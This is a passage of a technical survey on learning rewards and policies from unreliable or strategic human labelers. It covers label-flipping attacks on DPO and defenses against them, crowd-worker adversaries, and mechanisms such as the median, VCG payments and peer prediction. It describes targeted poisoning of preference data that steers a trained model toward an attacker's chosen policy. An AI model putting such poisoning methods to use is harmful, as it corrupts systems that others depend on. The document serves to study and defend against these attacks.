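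The table gives fuller results from the Reddit experiment, with 30% of the 160,000 labels flipped. The KL divergence measures how far each policy moved from the one plain DPO learns from clean labels, not how good its answers are. The targeted attack chose flips that together pushed the model toward a particular policy. WDPO was designed for changes in the population of labelers.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted attack |
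|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Plain DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

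In the "no attack" column, the developer knows there are no flips and sets K and rDPO's flip rate to zero. If the developer instead sets K to 48,000 and no attack happens, Soft-Trim-K has a divergence of 0.007, less than half of Trim-K's.

Against the targeted attack, Trim-K did worse than no defense. It removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons. Trimming lowered the share of flipped labels from 30% to 25%, but it also removed many good comparisons that were counteracting the flipped ones. The penalty provided most of the protection. It brought plain DPO down to 0.130, and adding trimming lowered this only to 0.118.

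rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack, although it had the correct flip rate both times. At a rate of 30%, its correction multiplies the gradient shift from each flip by 2.5, as in the privacy example. Random flips largely cancel out even after this increase, while targeted flips add up.

Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on smaller samples from three datasets. When the adversary flipped 30% of the labels, Trim-K with the penalty reduced the divergence from 0.110 to 0.039 on the Reddit data, from 0.120 to 0.071 on HH-RLHF, and from 0.071 to 0.030 on UltraFeedback. When the adversary flipped 5%, the same method raised the divergence by a factor of about two or more on all three datasets, for example from 0.015 to 0.030 on the Reddit data.

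Choosing K is also hard. In one test with 20% of the labels flipped, the researchers selected the K that brought the policy closest to one trained on clean labels, which a real developer would not have. For Trim-K without the penalty, the selected K removed nothing in eight of nine runs.

The scores are fixed only for linear models. In a small neural network, a flip's effect on the gradient changes during training. Without the penalty, trimming again made the targeted attack worse, raising the divergence from 0.213 to 0.297. With the penalty, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.141 to 0.115, and to 0.106 when the researchers recalculated the scores every 500 steps. They have no guarantee for this case, and large language models are even further from linear.

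### The cost of one more lie

The table compares these results with the liar game, leaving out constants and most logarithms. The last column is for a fixed number of lies.

| Setting | What the bound counts | Without lies | Added by one more lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar game with subset questions | Questions | log n | log log n |
| Contextual search | Costly mistakes | d·log(1/η) | A constant |
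| Dueling bandits | Lost reward over T rounds | d√T/κ | d/κ |
| Risk-sensitive RLHF | Lost value over T attempts | (d/κ)·√(T/α) | d/(κα) |
| Fixed dataset with uniform coverage | Lost value of the final policy | 1/√N | About 1/(ξN) |

In the liar game, the questioner needs a few more questions for each extra lie but still finds the exact goal. In the other settings, an extra lie reduces value, and the learner gets only an approximate answer. If the number of lies is fixed, this loss shrinks as data accumulates, because dC/κ becomes small compared with T, and C/N approaches zero.

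The difference is greater when lies are a fixed share of the answers. An adaptive questioner using subset questions recovers the exact goal for any share below one third, while a reward learner is left with some error at any share above zero. The candidates in a liar game are discrete, and the questioner can choose questions whose correct answers differ many times between any two candidates. But linear rewards can be arbitrarily close together, and honest labelers already disagree by chance, so an adversary can make one reward look like another close to it by flipping very few labels.

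Exact recovery becomes possible again if the learner knows that the true reward is on a short list. Suppose the true reward difference between the two kinds of answer is 1, and the learner knows it is either 1 or 2. If the learner picks whichever value is closer to its estimate, the adversary must push the estimate past 1.5, which requires flipping about 8.7% of the labels. If the possible values are only 0.1 apart, flipping 1% is enough to cause an error.

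## How many labelers must be honest?

The bounds so far limit the number or share of false answers, but an attacker usually controls people, or accounts on a labeling platform. The number of false answers they can give depends on who answers which questions. A dishonest labeler who answers every question can falsify all the answers, so no lie budget holds. If a thousand labelers answer one question each, a dishonest one can falsify only a thousandth of the answers.

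Dividing the questions among several labelers only makes sense if they are all describing the same goal. Nobody else can answer for the household robot's owner, so suppose instead that the manufacturer must choose one of 1,024 goals as the default for all its robots. It asks online workers which of two behaviors better follows its published guidelines. A share α of the workers are bad and may answer however they like, and the remaining share, h = 1 − α, are honest.

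### A fresh worker for each question

The manufacturer chooses each question and then draws a new worker at random from a large pool to answer it. The bad workers may know the true goal and all the earlier answers, and they may have agreed on a plan for every possible question, but none of this affects who is drawn. The next worker is bad with probability α, and an honest worker answers truthfully, so the next answer is wrong with probability at most α. If honest workers also answer wrongly by mistake with probability p, the limit is α + (1 − α)p, which is 28% when α is 20% and p is 10%.

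The adversary sets the error rate for each question, up to a limit below one half, but chance decides which answers are wrong. The error rate can be lower than this limit because bad workers may answer some questions truthfully. Statisticians call such errors *bounded noise* or *Massart noise*.

This brings the cost back to that of random errors. Suppose α is 20%, and the manufacturer runs a weighted search like the earlier one, in which each of the 1,024 goals starts at 1/1,024 and every question splits the total weight evenly. Each answer multiplies the weight of the goals that fit by 2(1 − α) = 1.6 and the weight of the others by 2α = 0.4, which keeps the total at 1. In bits (logarithms to base 2), a correct answer raises the true goal's weight by 0.68 and a wrong one lowers it by 1.32. If 20% of answers are wrong, the average gain is

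0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28,

which is 1 − H(0.2). The weight has to rise by 10 bits to get from 1/1,024 to nearly 1, so this takes about 10/0.28 = 36 answers. A bad worker who tells the truth only speeds this up. The leading term is therefore log n / (1 − H(α)), and it works for any α below one half, whereas chosen lies defeat yes-or-no questions at one third.

The manufacturer needs a margin on top of the 36 because it may draw more bad workers than expected. For independent errors, Dereniowski and colleagues prove that a margin proportional to (√(log n·log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ)) / (1 − H(α)) is enough, where δ is the accepted chance of naming the wrong goal. This margin grows more slowly than log n but is large in small problems. The earlier 84-question search, which uses replies that point toward the goal, also works here, with the same 1% risk of failure.

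Honest workers also make more mistakes on close comparisons. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) studies searches along a line where the chance of a "yes" rises gradually and may be near 50% around the target. If any point close enough to the target will do, the leading term in the number of questions is the same as with a fixed error rate, and the paper proves that no method can improve on it. But this guarantee requires that the chance of a "yes" never fall along the line, and bad workers can violate this condition by lying about some points and not others.

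These results cover only the number of questions asked. Computing time remains a problem for rewards with many adjustable weights. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) points out that giving each example to one random worker produces a type of noise for which fast algorithms had long been hard to find, even for learning very simple rules.

### When random assignment fails

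The argument holds only if the labeler for each answer is drawn independently. Suppose the manufacturer instead recruits through agencies, each of which supplies 12 workers who are all honest or all bad. The 84 questions then go to seven groups, and three bad groups are enough to exceed the search's limit of 25 false answers. If 20% of agencies are bad, the limit is exceeded 15% of the time, compared with 1% under independent draws.

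Workers on many platforms can also choose their tasks. If bad workers make up 20% of the pool, recognize the questions that matter to them, and are three times as likely as others to accept those questions, they give 43% of the answers to those questions. If they are five times as likely, they give 56%, and the majority answer is wrong. An attacker can have the same effect by opening more accounts. DePavia and colleagues assume that a new person answers every question, which a platform can ensure only if it can tell people apart.

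Sending all the questions at once lets bad workers compare their questions before replying and coordinate their lies. Each answer is still wrong with probability at most α, but the errors are then no longer independent, so the 36-answer calculation doesn't apply.

Disagreement among honest workers also reduces the share of bad workers that a majority vote can tolerate. If 20% of workers are bad and always answer wrongly, and 40% of the honest workers sincerely read the guidelines the other way on some question, a randomly drawn worker answers it wrongly with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%. Drawing more workers then makes the wrong answer look more certain. Errors that most labelers share need a different method.

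### Test questions with known answers

The manufacturer may want a rule it can apply to new cases, rather than one goal from a list. The simplest approach is to ask several workers about each training example and use the majority answer. If 70% of workers are honest and there are 10,000 examples, a standard bound shows that about 173 answers per example are enough for a 99% chance that every majority is right. For a million examples, about 230 are enough.

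Awasthi and colleagues prove that a method that alternates between collecting labels and training needs only a constant number of labels per example on average, if clearly more than half of the workers never make mistakes. Each worker labels just one example.

If fewer than half of the workers are perfect, the method also uses *golden queries*, questions that a trusted expert answers. Suppose 40% of the workers are perfect. If more than 60% of all workers agree on an answer, at least one of them must be perfect, so the answer is right. If neither answer gets more than 60%, the manufacturer asks the expert. Everyone who gave the wrong answer is bad, and they make up at least 40% of the pool. Excluding them raises the share of perfect workers to at least 40/60, or two-thirds, so majorities are then reliable and one golden query is enough. For any share h of perfect workers, Awasthi and colleagues'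 method needs at most 2/h golden queries, or ten when h is 20%. In a large crowd, the manufacturer excludes bad workers by first asking each new worker the questions that the expert has already answered.

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) allows even honest workers to make mistakes. Its method still needs only a constant number of expert answers, even when 80% of the workers are bad. However, each honest worker's error rate must be below h/16, which is 1.25% in that case. Labelers comparing summaries probably err far more often, since their rate of agreement suggested an error rate of about 17%.

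Zeng and Shen also use comparisons, such as "Which of these two patients is more likely to need intensive care?" Workers may find these easier than labeling each patient. For a rule with complexity d and a tolerated error ε, comparisons reduce the number of labels from roughly d/ε to roughly log(d/ε), but they do not reduce the total number of questions.

Test questions are less useful when honest workers make many mistakes. An honest worker with a 17% error rate has only a 16% chance of answering ten test questions perfectly, while a bad worker who lies only about a topic that comes up in a tenth of the questions has a 35% chance. A more lenient test would pass more workers of both kinds. Bad workers who recognize the test questions can also answer them truthfully and lie on the rest.

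Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, add that many tasks, such as translating a paragraph, have several equally good answers. When collecting preferences, a developer can be confident of the right answer only if one option is clearly better, and testing workers on those comparisons reveals little about how they answer close ones.

If at least half of the workers are good, a questioner can identify the bad ones without an expert. Awasthi and colleagues do this with about (1/ε)·log(m/δ) questions per worker, where m is the number of workers and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Their method requires that good workers disagree with the true rule on at most a fraction ε of cases and bad workers on at least 4ε. It does not cover workers in between, who lie only occasionally.

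### Returning several answers

Steinhardt and colleagues describe an attack that is possible when honest raters are a minority. The bad raters copy the honest raters' pattern of scores but shuffle the items. The data then contain several equally convincing groups of raters, and there is no way to tell from the data which group is honest. If 20% of raters are honest, there can be five such groups.

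A learner can still return one answer for each group. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies this approach, called *list-decodable learning*. The learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth. This list is similar to the list of goals that a questioner could return in the liar game.

Their clearest result concerns averages. Suppose each worker reports d numbers, such as the best settings for d features of the robot. The honest reports vary around the true average with a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, and the others can be anything. With at least d/h reports, the learner can almost certainly produce a list whose length is proportional to 1/h and in which one answer is within a constant times

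σ·√(log(2/h)/h)

of the true average. For 100 features and 20% honest workers, that takes 500 reports. The method works because bad reports that resemble the honest ones cannot move the average far, while reports that pull harder stand out as a separate cluster. If at least 51% of the workers are honest, one answer is enough.

A learner can then use a few trusted reports to select the right answer from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this *semi-verified learning* and expect about log m trusted reports to be enough for a list of m answers. Conversely, if three trusted reports are enough to learn something, a learner with none can draw random groups of three from the untrusted data and compute an answer from each group. With 20% honest workers, about one group in 125 is entirely honest, so a list of a few hundred answers probably includes a good one.

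The selected answer can be no more accurate than the best one on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced inaccurate lists, which also made learners with trusted data inaccurate. It therefore studies how accurate such lists can be.

The result for averages does not extend to preference comparisons. When Charikar and colleagues apply their general bound to yes-or-no labels with a logistic loss, the bound on the error is proportional to 1/√h. They call this essentially vacuous, because a model that ignores the data and assigns 50% to every answer has a loss of only 0.69. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward uses the same loss, so the method is more useful when workers report numbers than when they choose between options.

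### Finding the best items despite a dishonest majority

Steinhardt and colleagues consider a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection, such as the best 10% of a set of written answers. There are n workers and n items, and each worker rates a random selection on a scale from 0 to 1. The manager rates a few items too. Let β be the share of items the manager wants, and ε the acceptable shortfall in their average quality. Apart from constants, and with a 99% chance of success, the method needs

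- 1/(βh³ε⁴) ratings from each worker, and
- log(1/(hβε))/(βε²) ratings from the manager.

Neither number depends on n, so the manager's work does not increase with the size of the collection. But both can be very large. To find the best 10% of items with a shortfall of at most 0.1 when 20% of workers are honest, the formulas give 12.5 million ratings by each worker and about 6,200 by the manager. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number for each worker is probably higher than necessary, and they hope for a formula that would give about 1,600. They show that the number for the manager is close to the minimum when h is at most β.

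The method looks for a large group of workers who agree about which items are best. Two workers rarely rate the same items, so it fills in the missing ratings by assuming that opinions follow only a few patterns. If a fraction h of the workers are honest, at most 1/h separate groups can be as large as the honest one, and the method uses the manager's ratings to choose which one to trust. It also caps how many items each worker can place among the best. Without the cap, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would have more influence than an honest worker who gave them to a tenth.

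Honest workers can make far more mistakes here than Zeng and Shen allow. They can be harsh or lenient, and when items are either good or bad, each rating may be wrong 40% of the time. They only have to agree on average with the manager about which items are clearly better. But their errors must be independent, so the guarantee does not cover a bias that honest workers share.

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show how small the honest share can be. Each worker gives yes-or-no ratings to r random items, and honest workers err independently with probability p. A fixed number of trusted answers is enough to recover nearly all the true ratings if

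h > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

If each worker gives two ratings and honest workers make no mistakes, more than a quarter of the workers must be honest. If each worker gives ten ratings, the honest share must exceed only one in 1,024, or one in 159 if honest workers err 17% of the time.

Yes-or-no ratings of two items can form four patterns, such as yes-no. If more than a quarter of workers are honest and never wrong, the true pattern for every pair of items gets more than a quarter of the reports. At most three patterns can each get more than a quarter, so at least one is ruled out for each pair. Together, these restrictions leave only a few broadly different solutions, and the trusted answers are used to choose between them. If exactly a quarter of workers are honest, the bad workers can make all four patterns equally common, so the data contain no information.

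The number of workers required is on the order of n^r, where n is the number of items and r is the number of ratings each worker gives. For 1,000 items, that is a million workers if each gives two ratings and 10³⁰ if each gives ten.

Meister and Valiant also suggest a use that involves no dishonesty. A company with a large set of customer ratings could learn what full-time students like by asking a few students to rate a small number of products. The other customers count as bad workers only because their tastes differ. A developer could in principle recover a minority's preferences in the same way.

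### The game of coding

Dishonest labelers may have a reason to limit their lies, because some labeling platforms pay only for accepted work. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) studies adversaries with a similar incentive, who benefit only if the person collecting the data accepts it. Its intended application is networks that pay strangers to run machine-learning computations.

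Suppose several people report a number, and each honest report is within Δ of the truth. The collector accepts the reports if the highest and lowest differ by at most ηΔ, and then uses their midpoint as the estimate. The collector announces η in advance, and an adversary then chooses false reports to maximize its payoff, which rises with both the midpoint's error and the chance of acceptance.

One honest report is enough to limit the error. The midpoint of an accepted set is at most ηΔ/2 from every report, including the honest one, so it is at most (1 + η/2)Δ from the truth. This bound holds whatever the adversary wants. With the assumption about the adversary's motives, the collector may also get usable data, whereas an adversary who only wanted to cause disruption could send an absurd number every time and force the collector to reject everything.

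The table gives three examples with one honest and one adversarial report. Here Δ is 1, A is the probability of acceptance, and E is the mean squared error of accepted estimates.

| Collector's payoff | Adversary's payoff | Best η | Accepted | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25A − E | log E + ¾·log A | 6.75 | 81% | 10.07 |
| A/√E | log E + ¼·log A | 3.75 | 21% | 6.52 |
| A − E | log E + ¼·log(A + 0.3) | 2 | 0% | No accepted data |

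In the first example, the strictest sensible threshold, η = 2, would reduce the error to 2.10, but it would also reduce the acceptance rate to 37%. The collector prefers more data, even though the accepted estimates have about 30 times the mean squared error of an honest report alone. In the last example, the adversary loses little from rejection, and the collector ends up with no accepted estimates.

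Creating extra accounts does not help the adversary, because only the highest and lowest reports matter. If its accounts supplied both, the honest reports would lie between these extremes, and the midpoint of the extremes would tend to be closer to the truth. Under majority voting, however, extra accounts can help the adversary. Adding honest reports can leave the collector worse off, because the adversary changes its strategy in response.

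Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) extends the method from single numbers to lists of numbers. Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise*, prove that an adversary gains nothing by adapting its errors to the true value. Acceptance and accuracy depend only on how far each report is from the truth, so an adversary who draws from the same mix of errors without looking at the true value does equally well. They still require at least one honest report and a known Δ, and the adversary must not see the honest reporters' errors.

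The collector may not know how much the adversary values acceptance. *Learning from Acceptance* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) gives a method that learns a good threshold from a record of which reports it accepted. Its average loss relative to the best fixed threshold approaches zero over time. This guarantee assumes the adversary maximizes its payoff in each round without planning ahead. Handling an adversary who gives misleading responses early on is an open problem.

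These results apply more naturally to numerical ratings than to comparisons. Honest ratings can be close without being identical, but two workers' choices between the same two options either match or are opposite. The payoff assumption fits a worker who wants the fee, because that worker has a reason to stay close to the honest answers. It is less suited to a rival who would be happy to see the project fail, because the rival can accept having every report rejected.

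## What changes when labelers lie to get the outcome they want?

The guarantees so far assume a limit on either false answers or dishonest workers. Strategic labelers may all have a reason to lie, so no such limit applies. The system can instead combine answers in a way that ensures labelers gain nothing by lying.

Labelers can gain by lying only if they want different things, so there is no longer one true goal for the system to learn. The aim is instead a compromise, usually the policy with the highest *social welfare*, meaning the highest average value to the m labelers. To gain by lying, a labeler must also know roughly how the system combines answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats labelers as strategic once they understand that rule.

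### Strategyproof methods

Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method strategyproof if answering truthfully is each labeler's best choice, whatever the other labelers report. A method is *ε-strategyproof* if a labeler can gain at most ε by lying.

Suppose five colleagues share a writing assistant. Each has a weight on answer length, which is negative if they prefer short answers and larger in size the more they care. The true weights are −3, −2, −1, 1 and 2. Their average is −0.6, so an assistant that follows the average writes short answers. If the fifth colleague labels answers as someone with a weight of 6 would, the average rises to 0.2 and the assistant writes long answers.

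The median (middle value) is −1 in both cases. If the other four reports stay the same, the fifth colleague can only move the median between −2 and −1, so the assistant writes short answers whatever the fifth colleague claims. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes all strategyproof methods as, in effect, giving each labeler their favorite item from a menu that depends only on the other labelers' reports. In this example, the fifth colleague's menu contains only short answers.

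The median ignores how much people care, so it can favor the option with less total value. If five labelers' true weights are −1, −1, −1, 5 and 5, the average is 1.4 and long answers are worth 7 in total, but the assistant writes short ones because the median is −1. Averaging does better here only if people are honest. If all five exaggerate up to a limit of 10, the reports are −10, −10, −10, 10 and 10, and their average of −2 also favors short answers.

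### How one labeler can ruin the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues examined two published methods for learning from labelers with different preferences. One maximizes total welfare, and the other maximizes the welfare of the worst-off labeler. Neither is strategyproof, and a single lying labeler can eliminate almost all the welfare that the first method would otherwise achieve.

Their example uses a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose four of the colleagues care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 2.5, and the fifth cares only about how often the assistant mentions the company's name, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points. The system can choose between two policies:

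| Policy | Accuracy | Company name | Bullet points | True total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

If everyone is truthful, the system chooses A. The fifth colleague gains nothing by exaggerating the weight they put on the company's name, because even a weight of 10 adds only 0.1 to the value of B. But if they claim a weight of 10 on bullet points and zero on everything else, B appears to be worth 10.1, and the system chooses it. The fifth colleague gains 0.01, and the others lose everything they valued.

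The fifth colleague can make this claim just by always picking the answer with more bullet points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest colleague with a weight of 2.5 picks the more accurate answer 92% of the time when the two answers differ by one unit of accuracy. The liar is more consistent, so a check for erratic labelers would not catch them.

### The 1/m limit

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/m of the best policy's welfare, even with unlimited data.

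The proof treats voting as a special case of reward learning. Each candidate becomes an action the system can take, with its own feature, so that labelers can rank the actions in any order. A strategyproof learning method would therefore also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must be a dictatorship if at least three candidates can win. A dictatorship always follows one fixed voter, who has no reason to lie, and ignores the others.

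Suppose each of the five colleagues has a different favorite among many writing styles, which is worth 1 to that colleague. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each, and every other style is worth almost nothing to them. The shared second choice is worth 4.95 in total, while a dictator's favorite is worth about 1, roughly a fifth as much.

Choosing the dictator by lottery does not help, because every colleague's favorite is worth about 1 in total. A later theorem by Gibbard shows that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed candidates. A two-candidate rule could pick the shared second choice if it were in the fixed pair. The proof therefore considers many possible second choices, at least one of which will almost never be in the pair.

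The limit is a worst case and depends on labelers being able to rank three or more mutually exclusive options in any order. Methods can do better if the problem has more structure.

### The pessimistic median

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, applies the median to each feature separately. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's answers most probable.) It works with linear rewards and a fixed set of comparisons for each labeler:

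1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each labeler's answers to estimate their weights.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the region that probably contains the weights the labeler answered from.
3. Pick one point from each labeler's region and take the median of the m points on every feature. Doing this for all possible picks gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its value under the least favorable of these medians.
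5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The main assumption is that the features the system can produce form a *hyperrectangle*, a box with any number of dimensions, so the system can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. It can then choose each feature separately, as it did with length. If the system had the exact value of every reported weight, the method would be perfectly strategyproof.

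When estimates contain errors, a labeler can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose the colleagues' weights are again −3, −2, −1, 1 and 2, but each estimate could be off by 1.5, so the plausible medians run from −2.5 to 0.5. Since the median could be negative or positive, the pessimistic choice is medium length, which does no harm in either case. If the third colleague claims a weight of −3 instead of −1, the plausible medians run from −3.5 to −0.5, and the assistant writes short answers, which this colleague prefers.

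Let N be the number of comparisons that each labeler answers and d the number of features. Apart from constants and logarithms, a labeler can gain at most

c·√(d/N)

by lying. Here c is smaller when the labeler's comparisons give good evidence about every policy the system might choose. Coverage of the best policy alone is not enough, because a lie could lead the system to a very different one. Labelers cannot change c, which depends on the pairs they see and not on their answers. The hidden constant can be large, since it includes a slope factor like the 1/κ in the dueling-bandit bounds.

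The loss in welfare is at most proportional to

√(d/m) + c*·m·√(d/N),

where c* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the same bound for truthful labelers and for labelers who follow a *weakly dominant strategy*, one that is never worse for them than any alternative. Such labelers may exaggerate their weights but never reverse a sign. As in the example, exaggeration can even help the system by making the majority's direction clearer.

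The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the number of labelers, m, grows. The second comes from estimation and grows with m. Ignoring constants and coverage, the second term is smaller than the first only when N, the number of comparisons per labeler, exceeds m³. For ten labelers, that is 1,000 comparisons each, which takes about an hour at four seconds per comparison. For 100 labelers, it is a million each.

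The claim that the first term shrinks also needs a condition the paper does not state. Its proof relies on a lemma that the median of many labelers' weights approaches their average. This is true if the weights are distributed symmetrically, but not if, for example, 60% of labelers have a weight of −1 on length and 40% have a weight of 5. As more labelers are added, the median then approaches −1 and the average approaches 1.4. In such a population, the method keeps choosing short answers even though long ones have higher welfare.

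### When features compete

The hyperrectangle assumption rules out the voting examples behind the 1/m limit, in which choosing one action means giving up all the others. The assumption often fails in practice. For example, an assistant with a word limit must cite fewer sources to give more examples.

Suppose three colleagues use such an assistant, and it devotes all its spare space to the feature with the higher median weight:

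| Colleague | Weight on examples | Weight on sources |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.5 |
| Second | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 4 |
| Median | 2 | 2.5 |

If everyone is truthful, the space goes to sources. But if the second colleague claims a weight of 5 on examples, the median weight on examples rises to 3 and the space goes to examples instead, which this colleague prefers. So using the median no longer prevents lying, even with perfect estimates.

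The guarantee also covers only one kind of lie, in which the labeler picks a false reward function and answers every comparison according to it, with the usual random errors. It doesn't cover a labeler who lies about some topics and not others in a pattern that no single linear reward would produce. Kleine Buening and colleagues chose this definition of lying because labelers who could change individual answers might just be correcting their own errors, which is hard to distinguish from manipulation.

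The system must also know who gave each answer. Someone with three of the five accounts would control the median on every feature.

### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues found strategyproof methods that do not need a hyperrectangle. They assume linear rewards and a model that chooses between two answers to each prompt. Under a *voting-by-issues* rule, each labeler's reported reward counts only as a vote for one of the two answers to each prompt. More votes for an answer never lower the chance that the model gives it, and the model always gives an answer that every labeler votes for.

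Since a vote does not record how strongly a labeler prefers an answer, labelers cannot exaggerate, and voting for the answer they like less can only hurt them. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out honest voting as the best strategy here, because each vote has only two options and a labeler's total welfare is the sum over all prompts.

One rule of this type picks a labeler at random for each prompt and gives the answer that person would choose. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single trained model can give every labeler the same expected welfare as this lottery, exactly or to any desired precision. The model randomizes its answer to each prompt, which replaces the random choice of labeler.

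Ordinary RLHF pools all the labels without recording who gave them. If the training prompts resemble those the model later receives, this has the same effect on welfare as copying a randomly chosen labeler's answer to each prompt. Pooled RLHF is therefore strategyproof if labelers always pick the answer they prefer, but not if they follow the Bradley–Terry model. A Bradley–Terry labeler with a slight preference of 0.5 picks their preferred answer only 62% of the time, and can gain influence by picking it every time.

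These rules have the same weakness as the median. If a few people strongly prefer one outcome and most people mildly prefer the opposite, the majority usually wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the random-labeler rule can lose nearly all of the achievable welfare in such cases, even with two labelers.

In tests on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers, the rule lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mostly about how much each factor mattered, not about which direction was better. However, some of the 2,387 people who compared AI answers ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random, both under the rule and when the model maximized total welfare. The tests took people's estimated preferences as given, so they show how much welfare the rule loses but not whether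 real labelers would answer truthfully under it.

### Charging for influence

A system that charges labelers for their influence can account for strength of preference and still discourage lies. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialties, and bills each of them. Each group reports a reward function and its number of members. Training maximizes the total reported value minus a penalty for moving far from the original model.

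Without the bills, groups nearly always have a reason to lie. If a group values every possible answer but prefers some to others, it can understate the value of its least favorite so that the model gives that answer less often. Sun and colleagues prove that some lie of this kind benefits the group whatever the other groups report.

Their remedy extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which economists developed for auctions and public projects. Each participant pays for the harm their report does to everyone else. In the standard formula, which *Prices, Bids, Values* (2024) gives for auctions, the payment is

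(others' total value if the participant had stayed away) − (others' total value now).

Under the VCG rule, truthful reports of the original five weights on length lead to short answers, and nobody pays. If the fifth colleague claims a weight of 6, the answers become long, and the total value to the other four falls from 5 to −5. The liar then owes 10 for a change worth only 4 to them. When the weights are −1, −1, −1, 5 and 5, the VCG rule chooses long answers, whereas the median chose short ones, and again nobody pays.

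The rule is weak against groups of liars. If the fourth and fifth colleagues, whose true weights are 1 and 2, both claim 10, the answers become long. Neither owes anything, because the answers would still be long if either one's report were removed. The median of the reported weights would still be −1.

VCG payments also assume that a participant's overall benefit is the monetary value they place on the model's behavior minus what they pay. This is plausible for hospitals buying a service, but less so for crowd workers, who expect to be paid and will not pay to have their preferences counted. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment schemes are often impractical for this kind of training.

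The rule also requires each participant to have one fixed set of values. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that the rule's guarantee can fail when the participants are language models whose preferences change with the prompt. For any payment scheme, some choice of prompts makes lying strictly better than telling the truth.

### Paying for agreement

*Peer prediction* pays labelers according to how their answers compare with other people's. According to *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it for cases where nobody can check whether answers are true. It sets payments so that labelers expect to earn the most by answering honestly, whereas a simple bonus for agreeing with the majority would tempt them to guess what others will say.

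Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a version for comparisons. Suppose Ann compares summaries A and B, Ben compares C with B, and Cal compares C with A. If Ann chooses A, her payment depends on how C did in the other two comparisons:

- +2 if C beat B but lost to A, which places it between them.
- −2 if C lost to B but beat A, which makes the three answers a cycle.
- 0 if C won both or lost both.

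If Ann chooses B, the signs reverse. Her own opinion helps her predict what Ben and Cal will say. If she finds A better than B, then A is probably good and B probably poor, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. If C beats B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time, choosing A earns her 0.4 on average, and choosing B costs her 0.4. Adding a flat fee of 2 would keep her total from ever being negative.

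Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is each labeler's best response if the others are honest. This is weaker than strategyproofness, which requires honesty to be best whatever the others do. If all labelers follow the same strategy, no stable alternative pays more than honesty, and answering at random pays nothing on average. But if everyone reverses every answer, they earn the same as if everyone were honest. No payment rule can prevent this without outside knowledge of what honest answers look like.

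Chen and colleagues tested the payments on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. With the real rankings, more than 75% of people would have earned a positive amount, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. To limit differences in taste, they chose only women aged 30 to 49, mostly from the same parts of Japan. They report that the payments also worked in less uniform groups.

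The method needs labelers with similar tastes because Ann has to be able to predict Ben's and Cal's opinions from her own. Chen and colleagues give the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology while others want low prices and reliability. A labeler from the first group whose pay depends on two people from the second may earn more by lying. The payments would then push minority views out of the data.

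Peer prediction also assumes that labelers care only about their payment. A lie costs Ann 0.8 on average, so she will still lie if changing the final model is worth more than that to her. The method is therefore better suited to preventing careless answers than to stopping someone who wants a particular outcome.

### Reweighting labelers over time

If the system eventually finds out which answers were right, it can give accurate labelers more influence. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024), labelers want as much influence as possible over many rounds of training. For each pair of responses, a labeler reports a probability that the first is better. The system averages these reports, using a weight for each labeler, and trains on the result. Once customers have used the model, their experience reveals which response was better, and the system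 updates each weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

Here α controls how quickly the weights change, and the error is the gap between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

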